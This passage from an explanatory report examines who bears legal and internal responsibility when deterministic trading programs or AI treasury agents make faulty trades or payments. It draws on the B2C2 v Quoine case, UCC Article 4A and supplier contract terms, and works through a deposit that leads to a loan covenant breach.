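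B2C2's programmer had set those extreme prices in advance, mainly to protect the company if the market data ran out. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) rejected Quoine's argument that the trades were invalid because of a mistake. Since no one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, the majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the code until the trades took place. Quoine would have had a better case if the programmer had known that only someone making a mistake would accept such prices, and had set out to profit from that mistake, but the trial judge had found that he didn't.

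The majority added that a court can also take into account whether someone running a program later learned of the other side's mistake and let the program continue in order to take advantage of it. Ferncliff's treasurer should therefore intervene if she notices that a bank's program has been selling euros at half price all morning.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades because anyone who saw them would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords". His solution relies on a court's power to undo a contract that would be unfair to enforce. Singapore's courts have that power when only one party made a mistake, but according to the majority, English courts on balance seem not to. An English court could therefore reach a different result on the same faulty trade.

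Nobody knows how well this reasoning fits an AI agent. Both programs in the case were deterministic, so they always gave the same output for the same input, and it made sense to ask why the programmer had chosen that output. No programmer chooses the price that a language model offers on a particular night. A court might look instead at the treasurer who wrote the agent's instructions, or at the supplier's engineers. The trial judge expected the law to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own", and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers how it might do so for systems that run without human involvement.

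Ferncliff can settle some of this in its contracts with banks. For instance, they can agree that either side may cancel a trade made at an obviously wrong price if it objects within an hour. This is less useful for a trade made at 2 a.m., when staff may not notice the error in time.

### When software sends a payment

A bank mandate is the document in which a company tells its bank who may give instructions and up to what amount. The underlying US law is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. All 50 states have adopted Article 4A in nearly identical form, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026).

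Suppose Ferncliff's system uses its own valid login to send $400,000 to the wrong company. New York's version of the rules, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate, 2025), makes Ferncliff responsible for the payment if it authorised the order or is bound by it under agency law. Ferncliff gave the system the login, so it may be responsible under this test.

Even if a court decided that the order was unauthorised, Ferncliff would usually still have to bear the loss. The order counts as Ferncliff's if Ferncliff and the bank had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith and respected any recorded limits on Ferncliff's payments. An exception applies if Ferncliff can prove that the order came from neither someone it had trusted with payments nor someone who got into its systems or obtained the means to pass the security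 checks from a source it controlled. The Nevada Legislature's *Unenforceability of certain verified payment orders* expressly includes computer software among those means. The exception probably won't help a company whose own system made the mistake.

These rules give Ferncliff another reason to set its limits at the bank. If the bank has a record that the system may not pay more than $100,000 and sends $400,000 anyway, it hasn't followed Ferncliff's instructions and will find it much harder to make Ferncliff bear the loss. But if the limit exists only in Ferncliff's own software, the bank can't be at fault for missing it.

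A company can also take on more risk by trying to keep its agent working without interruption. Suppose the bank offers Ferncliff a reasonable procedure in which a second person releases every large payment. Ferncliff refuses because this would slow the agent down, chooses a weaker procedure, and agrees in a record to be bound by any order that passes it. The law then treats the weaker procedure as reasonable, which leaves Ferncliff with most of the risk.

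In the EU and the UK, a bank must normally refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise. But larger companies can agree to less protection, and their banks often ask them to. It also isn't clear whether a payment by a company's own AI agent is unauthorised just because the agent misinterpreted its instructions. The law firm Ashurst says it is unclear who is liable in such a case and advises covering this in the contract.

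European rules also normally require two separate proofs of identity for an electronic payment, and require that the payer be told the amount and the payee. The Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* points out that it is uncertain whose identity the bank checks when an agent pays. Regulators can exempt some payment systems that only businesses use, so these requirements are less of an obstacle for Maas than for a consumer's shopping agent. The IMF also lists liability among the unresolved questions about AI agents in payments.

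### What the software supplier owes

If Ferncliff has to bear the loss, it may hope to recover the money from the company that sold it the system. The contract will usually make that difficult. Business software contracts commonly include terms like these:

- the supplier doesn't promise that forecasts or recommendations will be accurate
- the customer must check the output before using it
- the supplier doesn't pay for lost profits or indirect losses
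- the supplier's total liability can't exceed the fees for the past 12 months
- the supplier isn't responsible for faults in the customer's data or in another company's AI model.

If Ferncliff pays $80,000 a year and a fault in the software costs it $400,000, it would recover at most $80,000. The duty to check the output is especially awkward under bounded autonomy. If a supplier sells software to act without review but the contract requires the customer to review everything, the customer bears nearly all the risk of using the product as advertised.

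Courts don't always enforce these terms. English law requires many exclusions in a supplier's standard terms to be reasonable, even between businesses, and German courts are often stricter. US courts are generally more willing to hold a business to what it signed, except perhaps where the supplier was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

Ferncliff probably can't get a large software company to accept unlimited liability. It has a better chance of negotiating a higher cap for payments that break its configured limits, advance notice of model changes, and access to the supplier's logs after an incident. COSO also suggests that vendor changes may call for a specific duty to notify the customer.

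The bank's liability may be limited too. Under Article 4A, a bank that makes a payment late generally owes interest. It doesn't owe wider losses, such as the cost of a loan default, unless it has expressly agreed to cover them.

### One deposit, two ways

The following case illustrates these points. On Monday, Ferncliff has $36 million in cash it can use immediately, with $11 million in an account at its lender and $25 million at other banks. Only two items will change that total during the week. A customer should pay $7 million into the lender account on Wednesday, and the lender will collect a $6 million loan instalment from it on Thursday. The forecast for Friday is therefore 36 + 7 − 6 = $37 million, $12 million above Ferncliff's buffer.

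The system chooses a 30-day deposit of $10 million at another bank and takes the money from the lender account. The system calculates that Ferncliff will still have $27 million.

But two weeks earlier, the sales department let the customer move from 30-day to 60-day terms and nobody updated the record, so the $7 million doesn't arrive. On Thursday, the lender account holds $1 million and the $6 million collection fails. The bank's notice arrives after the cut-off for transfers. On Friday morning, the treasurer reads it, moves $5 million from another bank and pays the instalment a day late.

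Friday is also the end of the quarter. Ferncliff's loan agreement includes a covenant (a condition the borrower must meet) requiring it to hold at least $22 million in immediately available cash at each quarter-end. It has $20 million (36 − 10 − 6). It can't withdraw the deposit early, and the bank may refuse to lend under the credit line because of the missed instalment. Without the deposit, Ferncliff would have had $30 million, and the customer's late payment would have done no harm.

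The lender eventually agrees to overlook both breaches for $150,000, and lawyers cost another $50,000. At 4% a year, the deposit earns about $33,000.

Under decision support, the system recommended this deposit and the treasurer placed it. Under bounded autonomy, the system placed it alone, because the board had allowed deposits of up to $10 million for up to 30 days.

| | Decision support | Bounded autonomy |
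|---|---|---|
| Outdated payment terms | The head of sales answers to the CFO | The same |
| The deposit | The treasurer answers to the CFO for approving it | The CFO answers to the board for the permission she proposed |
| No check that the lender account could cover the instalment | The treasurer, if her screen showed the account; otherwise the system owner | The system owner answers to the CFO |
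| The failed collection | The treasurer answers for not checking the account in time | The same, and monitoring is now a bigger part of her job |
| The breaches of the loan agreement | Ferncliff is liable to the lender | The same |
| The $200,000 cost | Ferncliff probably can't recover it | The same |

The legal position hardly changes between the two versions. The lender has no reason to care whether a person or a program placed the deposit, and the supplier will point out that Ferncliff's own data was wrong. The main difference is who answers for the deposit inside Ferncliff.

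Under decision support, whether it is fair to blame the treasurer depends on what her screen showed. If it showed only "Friday's cash: $27 million", she had no reason to suspect a problem. If it showed that a $6 million collection depended on one customer paying on time on Thursday, she should have chosen a smaller deposit or left the money where it was.

Under bounded autonomy, the CFO and the board need to explain why they let the system lock money up for a month. An overnight deposit would have come back on Tuesday, well before the lender's collection. Maas's rule that a person must approve longer deposits might have prevented the month-long deposit, although in the other version the treasurer approved it.

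Several records would help an auditor work out what happened:

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The customer's contract and the history of changes to its terms | Who agreed to 60 days, when, and whether they told anyone |
| The saved inputs to Monday's forecast | That the system was still using 30 days |
| A copy of the approval screen and the treasurer's reason | What she could have known (decision support only) |
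| The board minutes and the permission in force on Monday | Who allowed 30-day deposits, and on what evidence (bounded autonomy only) |
| The bank's messages, with times | When the collection failed and when someone read the notice |
| The quarter-end certificate to the lender | What the CFO told the lender about the covenant |

Many lenders require the CFO to certify each quarter whether the company has met its covenants. If Ferncliff's software counts the deposit as available cash, it will report $30 million, and the CFO may sign a false certificate. She is unlikely to be personally liable for an honest mistake, but she could be if she knew the deposit didn't count.

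The breach could also affect the published accounts. If the lender can demand repayment, US accounting rules may require Ferncliff to report the whole loan as due within a year, unless the lender waives that right for more than a year. The CFO then has to decide whether one missing update to a customer's payment terms is a control weakness that she must report to the auditors before she signs the quarterly accounts.
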